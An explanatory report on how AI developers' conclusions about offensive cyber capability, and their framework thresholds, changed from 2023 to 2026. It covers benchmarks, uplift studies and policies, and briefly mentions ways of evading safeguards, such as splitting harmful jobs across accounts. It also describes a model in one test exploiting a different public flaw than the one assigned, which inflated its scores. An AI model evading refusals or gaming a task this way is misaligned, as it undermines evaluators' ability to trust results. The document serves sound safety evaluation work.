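# How AI Developers' Conclusions about Offensive Cyber Capability Changed, 2023 to 2026

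## What a cyber verdict is and what it rests on

When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, it usually publishes a system card (some developers call this a model card) describing the tests it ran and the conclusions it drew about several dangers. The cyber verdict is its conclusion about the danger that the model could help someone attack computer systems. This verdict can be as short as the single sentence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which says the company believes the model meets its Critical threshold. The evidence for that verdict is six automated benchmarks, a set of supervised attacks on real software, and tests by an outside firm, Irregular.

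Developers reach such verdicts using the scale in a framework, a standing policy that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also describes how test results lead to a verdict. For each automated test, the company picks in advance an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached a level of concern. Staff gather the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper work by human experts. It weighs all the evidence it has, including how sound the tests were, so no score alone determines the verdict. Company leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee, and the company may redact or summarise what it publishes. A cyber verdict is therefore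 a judgement by a company that wants to release the model. That doesn't make the verdict wrong, but it is a good reason to read it separately from the scores.

### Capability, uplift, safeguards and risk

Capability is what a model can do when nothing holds it back. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the tools already available. A model can have a capability but provide little uplift. For example, a model that can operate a well-known network scanner gives almost no uplift to a criminal who has run the same scanner for ten years. Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if the outcome is "net new", meaning that it could not be achieved at that scale, at that cost, or by those people using tools that existed without frontier AI. OpenAI gives 2021 as a reference year.

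Uplift can also mean two things. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and at larger scale. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described an almost pure case of throughput uplift. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had observed many more AI-assisted attacks since September, and that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Yet the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. A developer who found "no uplift" from such tools would be right about capability but badly wrong about throughput.

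How much uplift a capability gives an attacker depends on which stage of an attack it helps with. Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks, the stages that take the most time, effort or skill. Finding a previously unknown flaw can take an expert months, so a model that does it in a day lets more people carry out attacks that need one. Speeding up a step that was already quick and easy changes little, however well the model scores on it.

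Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to restrict what users can do with a model's capabilities: refusals trained into the model, monitors that block its output, account bans, and limits on who gets access. They can greatly change the results the same model produces. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates a flaw by abusing it) with standard safeguards, and 92% under trusted access, a programme that gives vetted security professionals a model with fewer cyber restrictions.

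Serious harm may still happen despite a model's safeguards. That risk depends on things no capability test measures, such as whether someone tricks the model out of its refusals, splits a harmful job across several accounts, or takes over a trusted user's account. It also depends on what counts as serious. OpenAI's framework reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so a model could make ordinary fraud much easier without changing the verdict. The risk may be low because strong safeguards restrict a capable model, or because the model is too weak to do much damage, which will stop being true as models improve.

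### How an attack unfolds

A typical attack on a company starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns which machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works there. The attacker then gains first access, perhaps through a deceptive email or a flaw in an exposed server. This access is often through an ordinary user's account with few rights, so the attacker looks for a way to gain more privileges, ideally those of an administrator. The next stage is lateral movement, in which the attacker goes from machine to machine and collects passwords and other credentials. The final goal might be to steal data, lock files or halt a production line.

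Security professionals divide this sequence differently. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the American consultancy Booz Allen, has separate stages for establishing a stable foothold and for obtaining credentials. The widely used model from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven stages, including preparing the malicious code and setting up the remote channel through which the attacker controls infected machines. In either version, the stages require different skills, and failure at one can end the attack.

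Several links depend on flaws in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can abuse, and an exploit is working code that abuses it. A vulnerability is a zero-day if the software's maintainers don't know about it, and it becomes an N-day once someone discloses it. N-days are easier to exploit because the published fix shows where the flaw was, and they stay useful to attackers until people update their software. A hardened target is a system with modern security protections switched on, as opposed to a deliberately weak one. Hardening comes in degrees, and a model that breaks a browser component in a test environment hasn't necessarily broken the whole browser.

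### What each kind of test covers

| Kind of test | What happens | Part of an attack it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model answers questions about security | Background knowledge only |
| Capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) | The model breaks into one prepared target and recovers a hidden string | Usually a single step, such as finding and using one weakness |
| Exploit benchmark | The model turns a known vulnerability into a working exploit | The code behind first access or a gain in privileges |
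| Cyber range | The model attacks a simulated network through many linked steps | Privileges, lateral movement and the goal; sometimes the earlier stages too |
| Test on real software | The model looks for zero-days in products that people use and tries to exploit them | Discovery and exploitation under realistic protections |
| Uplift study | People attempt a task with and without the model | Whatever the task covers, with uplift measured directly |

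How much a score means depends on the details of the test. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, contains 41 N-days in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives the source code, a short description of the bug, the fix, and both the flawed and the repaired program. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps, pooled over five attempts. ExploitGym has 869 challenges and gives no partial credit. To pass, the model must run its own code on the target through the intended flaw. A 60% on one benchmark is therefore barely comparable to a 60% on the other. In both, the model works with vulnerabilities that someone else has already found.

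Cyber ranges test whether a model can chain attack steps together. The tasks in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) run from reconnaissance to lateral movement across connected machines. Long chains are hard because the chance of failure grows with each step. The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has 32 steps. A model that completed each step 95% of the time, with no second tries, would finish only about 19% of its runs. Ranges make other things easier. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its ranges at that time were small, undefended networks, and the model started with initial access. The tougher design in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) added decoy machines and defensive pressure, and AI systems often hit the decoys and left warning signals behind.

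Tests on real software come closest to measuring the skill that worries people most, but they are slow and expensive. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own experts ran the model against a browser and an operating-system kernel. They could supervise it for safety and check its findings, but the rules barred them from giving it ideas or steering its research. Such help would have made it impossible to tell whether the result measured the model's skill or the experts'.

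Even taken together, the usual tests miss parts of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, including requests for help with researching targets, writing more convincing fraudulent emails and sifting stolen documents. They concluded that evaluators pay much attention to exploitation but too little to reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access to a system after a break-in. A verdict that rests on CTFs and exploit benchmarks is therefore mostly evidence about the middle of an attack.

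### Why developers test without safeguards

A model scores zero on any task it refuses, even one it could have done. On a biology test in the GPT-6 Astra card, the model scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal is counted as a correct answer. OpenAI therefore calls for capability tests to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. The company is trying to estimate what a determined attacker could extract, and such an attacker will try to get around the refusals. Judging whether safeguards are strong enough also requires knowing what the model could do without them.

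Government testers do the same. For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI ran models on its hardest range with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it warns that the results don't reflect performance where safeguards are active. Headlines about such tests therefore describe capability and don't show what an ordinary subscriber could get the same model to do.

### Tools, time and tokens

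Even with the refusals gone, the score depends on how much work the tester lets the model do. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and testers usually cap the number per attempt to keep costs down. Older models gained little from a higher cap because they got stuck early. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular found that recent models benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In the paper's illustration, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

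AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the same effect by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the strongest models tested, the estimate was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's runs at the 50-million cap cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60, which a criminal group could easily afford.

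So a low score may mean only that the tester stopped early, and OpenAI describes its own evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do. That is mostly right, but scores can also overstate a model's ability. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one that was already public and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI acknowledges that such exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the results.

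### Counting repeated attempts

Testers often let a model try each task several times. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 10%, that chance is about 41% with 5 attempts, 65% with 10 and 96% with 30.

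Independence is a strong assumption. Two models that each solve 10% of a hundred tasks on a single try can have very different pass@30 scores. If a model has a 10% chance on every task, its pass@30 will be about 96%. If it solves ten of the tasks every time and never solves the other ninety, because it lacks some skill they require, its pass@30 will stay at 10%.

Which number matters depends on the attacker's situation. Someone developing an exploit against their own copy of a browser can fail 29 times undetected and will know at once if the thirtieth attempt works, so pass@30 is the fairer measure. On a live network, each failure may set off an alarm, so the single-attempt rate is more realistic. The two numbers can differ widely even for a very strong model. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten long offensive tasks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench at least once, but its average success rate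 was 59%.

### From no meaningful uplift to Critical

Developers' conclusions about offensive cyber capability changed greatly between 2023 and 2026. Two years before AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to AISI's account in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Developers reported no meaningful uplift, and OpenAI still wrote in its 2025 framework that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the later Critical verdict by saying that, with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

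These two verdicts measure slightly different things. "No meaningful uplift" compares an attacker who has the model with one who doesn't, while the Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes what the model can do by itself, regardless of what attackers could already do. Much of the difference between the verdicts comes from growth in capability, but some of it may come from a change in the question developers were asking.

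## Early findings of no meaningful uplift, 2023 to mid-2024

Between March 2023 and August 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta tested their models for offensive cyber capability, and all four reported little cause for concern. "No meaningful uplift" is a fair summary of their conclusions, but the evidence varied a lot. Only Meta measured uplift, by timing people as they attacked practice systems with and without its model. The others inferred low uplift, or low risk more generally, from expert opinion or from how their models performed on their own.

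### Expert probing

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and the accompanying system card. More than 50 experts took part, in fields including chemistry, law and cybersecurity. OpenAI didn't disclose how many worked on cybersecurity, and it published no cybersecurity scores.

The cyber experts examined software flaws and social engineering, or deceiving people. They found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to fit in its context window, but it was poor at building exploits for them. In social engineering, it was bad at factual tasks such as listing targets, but it drafted realistic messages once an expert supplied background on a target. One expert used it to write phishing emails to a company's employees.

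In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI concluded that the model was no better than attackers' existing tools at several stages of an attack, and worse at finding new vulnerabilities. It also wrote that the model continued a trend of "potentially lowering the cost of certain steps" of an attack, and that it might speed up tasks such as summarising data collected in an attack. These findings suggest that GPT-4 gave attackers little new capability but could help them do some of their existing work faster.

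Experts can compare a model with the tools they use every day, which automated scoring can't do. But outsiders can't repeat the exercise, and OpenAI called it "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". Another limitation is that the experts worked with early versions of the model, as did the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources. OpenAI noted that the final model had a longer context window than the versions the Center had tried.

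### Challenge sets

Google tested several versions of its first Gemini models on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, giving them access to a Bash shell, a program that runs typed commands. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the stronger versions solved various entry-level challenges, but that all versions struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning. Google also asked the models to spot vulnerabilities and security fixes in short pieces of source code, and called their accuracy "notably low". It gave no scores and didn't state how many challenges it had used. Outside groups also tested Gemini Ultra's cyber capabilities, mostly with safety filters on because Google wanted results that reflected ordinary use. Those results are therefore a poor guide to the model's full capability.

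In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested models on hacking challenges at three levels of difficulty. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the easy challenges came from an academic benchmark called InterCode-CTF, the medium ones were Google's own, and the hard ones came from Hack The Box, a site where security professionals practise. With a range of difficulty, evaluators can distinguish a model that fails at everything from one that has mastered the basics.

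*The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports Anthropic's tests of a version of Claude 3 Opus that rarely refused requests. The tests covered six classes of expert-level tasks in finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. The model would reach Anthropic's next safety level, ASL-3, if it succeeded at least once in five tries in at least two classes and the company's security researchers judged that the transcripts showed an expert's intuition. The result depended mostly on the researchers' judgment, because the numerical threshold was lenient. A model that succeeds on 13% of single tries has an even chance of succeeding at least once in five.

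Opus scored 30% on one vulnerability-finding task, but the advisers weren't worried, because the model had needed substantial hints and the test assumed that the attacker had already reached the difficult last step. Without hints, Opus made no meaningful progress on any of the tasks and tended to try generic exploits. It also failed at least three of five tasks in a separate test of autonomous operation, which included a basic database attack and a self-spreading program.

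OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has the most informative numbers of the period. OpenAI tested the model on 172 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks in web attacks, reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form), remote exploitation and cryptography. The model had ten attempts at each task, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt, and could use the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system built for security testing. It solved 19% of the high-school tasks, 0% of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. These are pass@10 scores, which count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, so single-attempt scores would be no higher and probably lower. OpenAI didn't publish the number of tasks at each level, but with 172 in total, 1% is probably one task.

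The model's first ideas were often reasonable, and it could correct mistakes in its code. It usually failed because it stuck with a strategy that wasn't working. It also missed key insights and sometimes filled its context window by printing large files. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended rating its cybersecurity risk as low.

A score like this depends heavily on the challenges. *Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2025) tested the same model on Bandit, a set of exercises in which much of the work is navigating a Linux file system, and the model solved 80% of them. It did best where a single command was enough to get the flag.

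### Meta's study with human participants

Meta studied Llama 3 405B, the largest of a family of models that anyone could download. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* summarises the study, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes it in more detail.

Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each person first spent an hour attacking a practice target on Hack The Box, with internet access but no language model. They then spent an hour on a different target of similar difficulty, this time with Llama 3 405B also available in a chat window. Meta recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed (reconnaissance, finding a vulnerability, exploiting it, gaining privileges) and how long each phase took.

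With the model, novices completed 22% more phases on average and took about 9 minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved under 2 minutes on each. Neither group's change in success was statistically significant, so both changes could easily be due to chance. No novice finished every phase of either challenge, even with the model. Experts' comments were mixed, and one described the AI as being "as bad as I am" at such targets. Novices reported less mental effort and faster learning.

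*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports "insignificant uplift" over the internet alone, which does not rule out some uplift. With 31 people in a group, even a test that compares each person's two results will usually miss a modest effect. The test has an 80% chance of detecting an average gain at the usual 5% significance level only if that gain is at least about half the standard deviation of the individual gains ((1.96 + 0.84)/√31 ≈ 0.5). Suppose, using invented but plausible figures for a four-phase task, that novices averaged 1.5 phases without the model and that their individual gains had a standard deviation of 1.2 phases. The study would then reliably detect only gains of at least 0.6 phases, or 40%, and would usually miss a true gain of 22%. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their design could detect only large effects.

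The design also makes it hard to tell in which direction the result is biased. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so some of the novices' improvement may have come from practice. But the result may also understate the model's benefit, because some participants ran short of time when the session ran into their meetings, and some let the model finish long answers they would normally have cut off. Giving half the participants the model first would have controlled for practice, but it would not have fixed these two time problems.

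The study is still good evidence against a large effect in that setting. A mid-2024 chat assistant didn't enable technically able novices to carry out a full attack in an hour. Wan and colleagues add that the phases novices may have finished faster with the model wouldn't have taken much longer without it, so the model didn't remove the bottleneck. The study couldn't show what happens over weeks of work or with a model that runs tools itself.

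Meta separately tested whether Llama 3 could carry out the phases of a ransomware attack on a Windows server with known vulnerabilities by generating and running commands on a Kali Linux machine. Wan and colleagues report 85 runs, while the summary paper reports 20 for the 70B model and 23 for the 405B. Both report that the models found open ports efficiently but failed at every exploit they attempted.

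### What each verdict compared

| Source | Wording of the conclusion | What the model was up against |
|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | "doesn't improve upon existing tools" for three stages of an attack | Attackers' other software |
| *Gemini* | "all models struggled" with longer challenges | Nothing outside the test |
| Anthropic, on Claude 3 | "no indicators of catastrophic risk" | A threshold in its framework |
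| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | "insignificant uplift" | The same people with only the internet |
| OpenAI, on GPT-4o | "low risk" | The risk levels in its framework |

Only the GPT-4 and Llama 3 conclusions are about uplift. Anthropic's conclusion could be true even if a model provided a fair amount of uplift, since the model could make many small attacks easier without coming close to causing a catastrophe.

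Meta also used a weaker comparison. It had Llama 3 405B try to talk simulated victims into compromising their own security, and human graders rated its persuasiveness 2.62 out of 5 on average, against 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Wan and colleagues concluded that the Llama models were unlikely to pose a greater risk than existing alternatives. That may well be true, but a developer who compares each release with its rivals can find no added risk every time while attackers' options keep improving. OpenAI later used 2021 as its reference year, which avoids this problem.

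### From low scores to low uplift

A low score is weak evidence of low capability if the testers didn't get the best out of the model. Several of GPT-4o's failures look fixable with ordinary engineering. A tool that cuts off long output would stop a large file from filling the context window. In the Bandit exercises, the model kept losing track of its working directory, and the researchers pointed out that it wouldn't need to keep track if it could change directory. Anthropic thought that better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of Claude 3's failures. Meta's exploit tests used plain prompts, and Google researchers showed that better tools, provided through a system called Naptime, improved results on that kind of task.

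The most striking result against the early findings of no meaningful uplift came in April 2024, a year after OpenAI's experts had found GPT-4 poor at building exploits. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent 15 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, and it exploited 13. GPT-3.5, every open model they tried, and two standard security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none.

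The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Wan and colleagues object that Fang's team didn't release its prompts or test set, and they cite a critic who suspected that the agent was only applying exploits already in circulation. GPT-4 succeeded on 9 of the 11 flaws that postdated its training data. It can't have memorised exploits for those, though an agent with web search could still find published code. Running a known exploit takes less skill than writing a new one, but it is still useful to attackers, and OpenAI's testers hadn't measured it.

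A model can also help an attacker without being able to carry out an attack alone. Suppose an attack takes an expert 40 hours, 16 of them spent reading documentation and writing small scripts. A model that halves those 16 hours shortens the job by a fifth, even if it scores zero on a test of carrying out the whole attack. When testers gave Claude 3 Opus detailed hints about the structure of an exploit, it often produced a script that needed only a few corrections to work. Anthropic counted the need for hints as a sign of weakness, which is reasonable for a test of autonomous skill, but a skilled attacker could supply those hints. For biology, Anthropic had run a trial comparing groups with and without Claude and found a minor gain in accuracy. It reported no such trial for cyber.

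A high score also doesn't guarantee much uplift. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that testers also need to ask whether attackers would adopt a model and how much damage they could then do. They tested frontier models as assistants for cyber work and found that the models usually complied but were only moderately accurate. They rated the risk of this use as moderate because it gave attackers limited advantages.

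### Were the verdicts right for their time?

The early findings were probably correct, as long as they are read as ruling out large uplift. The tests had different weaknesses but produced similar results. Refusals can't explain Claude 3's poor results, because Anthropic tested a version that rarely refused. Lack of time probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's, since models of that generation gained little from longer runs. In Meta's study, people supplied the planning and persistence that the models lacked, and the gain was still too small to distinguish from chance.

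Outside testers reached similar conclusions. METR, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-4o on 86 long tasks, some of them in cybersecurity, and found no significant increase in capability over GPT-4. AISI also recalled models that could barely manage beginner-level tasks. Its testers started with chat-based probing in 2023 and built harder tests as models improved, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reprinted by OODA Loop. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) concluded that models needed further work to become proficient at writing exploits. In July 2024, Meta found no evidence that any AI system beat traditional methods at finding flaws in programs of realistic size.

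None of the tests was sensitive enough to rule out a small uplift. OpenAI had reported some uplift for phishing and routine work from the start, and the novices in Meta's study may have had some. Microsoft reported in 2024 that attackers might already be using language models for reconnaissance and vulnerability research.

The conclusions also applied only to the models the developers had tested. In June 2024, three months after Claude 3, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable in the areas relevant to risk, though still below its thresholds. Companies that host their models can tighten access if they revise a conclusion. Meta couldn't restrict copies of Llama 3 that people had already downloaded, and the filter it recommended, Llama Guard 3, works only if whoever runs the model installs it. Meta's conclusion therefore had to remain true even with tools and training methods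 that attackers might add years later.

According to Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, even a Claude model from the following year lagged behind human experts and had trouble attacking networks without help. By August 2025, OpenAI had stopped reporting results on high-school-level challenges, on which GPT-4o had scored 19%, because they had become too easy to be useful for assessing risk (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

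## How frameworks define high and critical cyber capability

GPT-4o's low rating in 2024 came from a four-level scale in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). A Low model could help attackers with work such as translation and data analysis but couldn't meaningfully carry out parts of an attack. A Medium model made skilled operators much faster at key tasks, and OpenAI suggested a time saving of more than twofold as the cut-off. High and Critical models could do the hard parts of an attack themselves.

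In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work under the framework. It also rewrote the definitions of the two upper levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it meets either the exploit condition or the strategy condition in the table.

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Without human intervention, the model develops proofs of concept for "high-value exploits against hardened targets", or it carries out such operations from start to finish when someone gives it a detailed strategy | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance because it can attack "reasonably hardened targets" from start to finish by itself, or can find and exploit "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" automatically |
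| Critical: exploit condition | Without human intervention, the model finds and builds working zero-day exploits of all severity levels "across all software projects" | The model does the same "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Critical: strategy condition | Given only a high-level goal, the model devises and executes "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | Unchanged |

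OpenAI's High level became much easier to reach between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, its example of a high-value exploit was a zero-click attack on iOS, which takes over an iPhone without its owner tapping anything. Few people can build one. The 2025 definition has no such example, and a flaw in an ordinary company server could count as an "operationally relevant" vulnerability.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the new High definition vague. The critic also worried that AI might make human attackers far more productive before it automated their work, and that such a model would fall short of High. The definition could still cover such a model, because OpenAI lists automation as one way of removing bottlenecks and doesn't exclude others. But the old Medium level covered this case explicitly and gave a number for it, and nothing replaced that provision.

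The Critical threshold also became easier to reach, though only through the exploit condition. A model that could break all software could also break many hardened systems, so any model that met the 2023 condition would meet the 2025 one, but not vice versa. Read literally, the old condition was almost impossible to meet, because a single well-written program that resisted the model would keep it below Critical. OpenAI didn't fully update the surrounding text, which still describes the associated risk in terms of exploits "for all software".

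### What happens when a model reaches a level

OpenAI also changed how its capability levels affect development and deployment. In 2023 it planned to score each model twice on the same scale, before and after adding safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower. Since 2025 the level has described capability alone, and OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough.

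A High model needs security controls against theft and, before outside release, protection against misuse. Large-scale use inside the company also requires protection against harmful actions by the model itself. For Critical, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The 2025 framework didn't specify any, but OpenAI expected to update it before a model reached Critical capability.

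In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, as early evidence suggested its Astra model might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite already under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still gave both Critical conditions in their 2025 wording, so the company reached its first Critical verdict using definitions from a framework it had already decided to revise.

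OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, and has three cyber tiers. Tiers 2 and 3 mostly reuse the wording of High and Critical, while Tier 1, the lowest, is broad. It includes material technical help with active attacks that use known methods, and OpenAI's examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations. The tools behind the faster and cheaper attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in 2026 could fall in this tier. The document counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's.

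### Google DeepMind's move from capability to expected harm

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set two "critical capability levels" for cyber. A model reached the autonomy level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. It reached the enablement level if it could let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. A model could plausibly reach either level without the other. For example, it might be able to automate thefts from thousands of poorly defended firms but not help an amateur disrupt a power grid.

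The second version, from Google DeepMind (2025), kept the autonomy level and replaced enablement with uplift. A model reached the uplift level if its help cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. This was, in principle, the most measurable of Google's definitions, because someone can estimate the cost of an attack with and without the model.

In September 2025 Google dropped the autonomy level and the tenfold figure. The company said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict governance. The one remaining level, which is still in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), applies to a model that gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The baseline is a world without generative AI, so a model can meet the definition even if a rival's model is equally helpful.

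Expected harm is closer to what people care about than exploit counts are, but it is much harder to establish from tests. If a model raises the chance of a $20 billion attack in a given year from 10% to 15%, expected harm rises by $1 billion. CTFs and cyber ranges can't measure either probability, because both depend on how many attackers want to carry out such an attack, whether they get access to the model, and how defenders respond. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every test score and still disagree about whether the model meets a threshold based on expected harm.

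The 2026 version, 3.1, also introduced "tracked capability levels", which sit below the critical ones and trigger a proportionate response to significant but less severe harm. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that might evade oversight. It set none for cyber, though it may add more levels later. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* raised the recommended protection against theft for models at the critical cyber level by adding measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Google argued that the drawbacks of even stricter security probably outweighed the benefits, because automated defence and social adaptation would limit the damage from a stolen model.

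### The alert threshold

Google tests its models at intervals, so a model could pass a critical level between two assessments. To prevent this, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the critical level. It may use test results, expert judgement and other evidence to choose that threshold.

The necessary gap between the alert threshold and the critical level depends on the speed of progress. If a single score rises steadily by *r* points a month, full assessments are *m* months apart, and the critical level is at *C*, the alert threshold must be no higher than *C* − *rm*. As an invented example, if the critical level is 80 points, the score rises 5 points a month and assessments are three months apart, the alert threshold can be at most 65. If the rate of progress doubles, the company has to lower the threshold to 50 or test twice as often, which would leave even less time to react.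 Google lists both as steps it may take.

When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response, which usually includes safeguards. If Google decides the model is still far from critical and the risk is acceptable, it can change the alert threshold instead. This is sometimes reasonable, because an alert that every new model triggers isn't useful. But it also lets the company move the threshold after a model has reached it, so readers of a system card need to know whether the threshold has changed and why.

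OpenAI has no published buffer of this kind for cyber. Under its precautionary rule, it may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule this out. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI applied the rule to Astra, tightening its controls and pausing internal work that didn't meet them before it had concluded that the model was Critical. Google's alert prompts a closer look, whereas OpenAI can apply safeguards as soon as it can't rule out a level. The weakness of OpenAI's rule is that it depends on how much evidence the company requires to rule a level out, and a developer satisfied with a few low scores will rarely need to invoke it.

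Both companies can also take competitors' models into account. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as it says so publicly, overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider similar models that anyone can already use. The safeguards a model requires can therefore become weaker even if its cyber level stays the same.

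### Anthropic's policy

When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, cyber skill alone could have moved a model up to ASL-3. In October 2024, the company rewrote its policy to set formal capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but moved cyber operations to a list of capabilities under investigation.

That list described the concern in terms similar to OpenAI's. It covered models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of zero-days, writing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, document notable results and consider limiting access, but no result would automatically require ASL-3 safeguards.

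Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model if it was far enough below the existing thresholds or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. The policy had no cyber threshold, so a model's hacking skill could not trigger a binding rule the way approaching the biological threshold could.

Anthropic restructured the policy again in February 2026. Under earlier versions, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate parts for industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review. Its main thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems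 and automated research, and it still has no equivalent threshold for cyber.

In April, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, though it wrote in the system card that the policy hadn't required this. The policy had no threshold for cyber capability, so outsiders couldn't check the decision against a definition set in advance. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, and the last revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

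### Thresholds that start from the outcome or the attacker

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 defines risk by the outcomes to be prevented and how much a model contributes to them. It lists three for cyber. The first is the automated compromise, from start to finish, of a large corporate network that follows best practice, with up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication. The second is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. The third is widespread economic damage through fraud and scams, which OpenAI's cyber levels don't mention.

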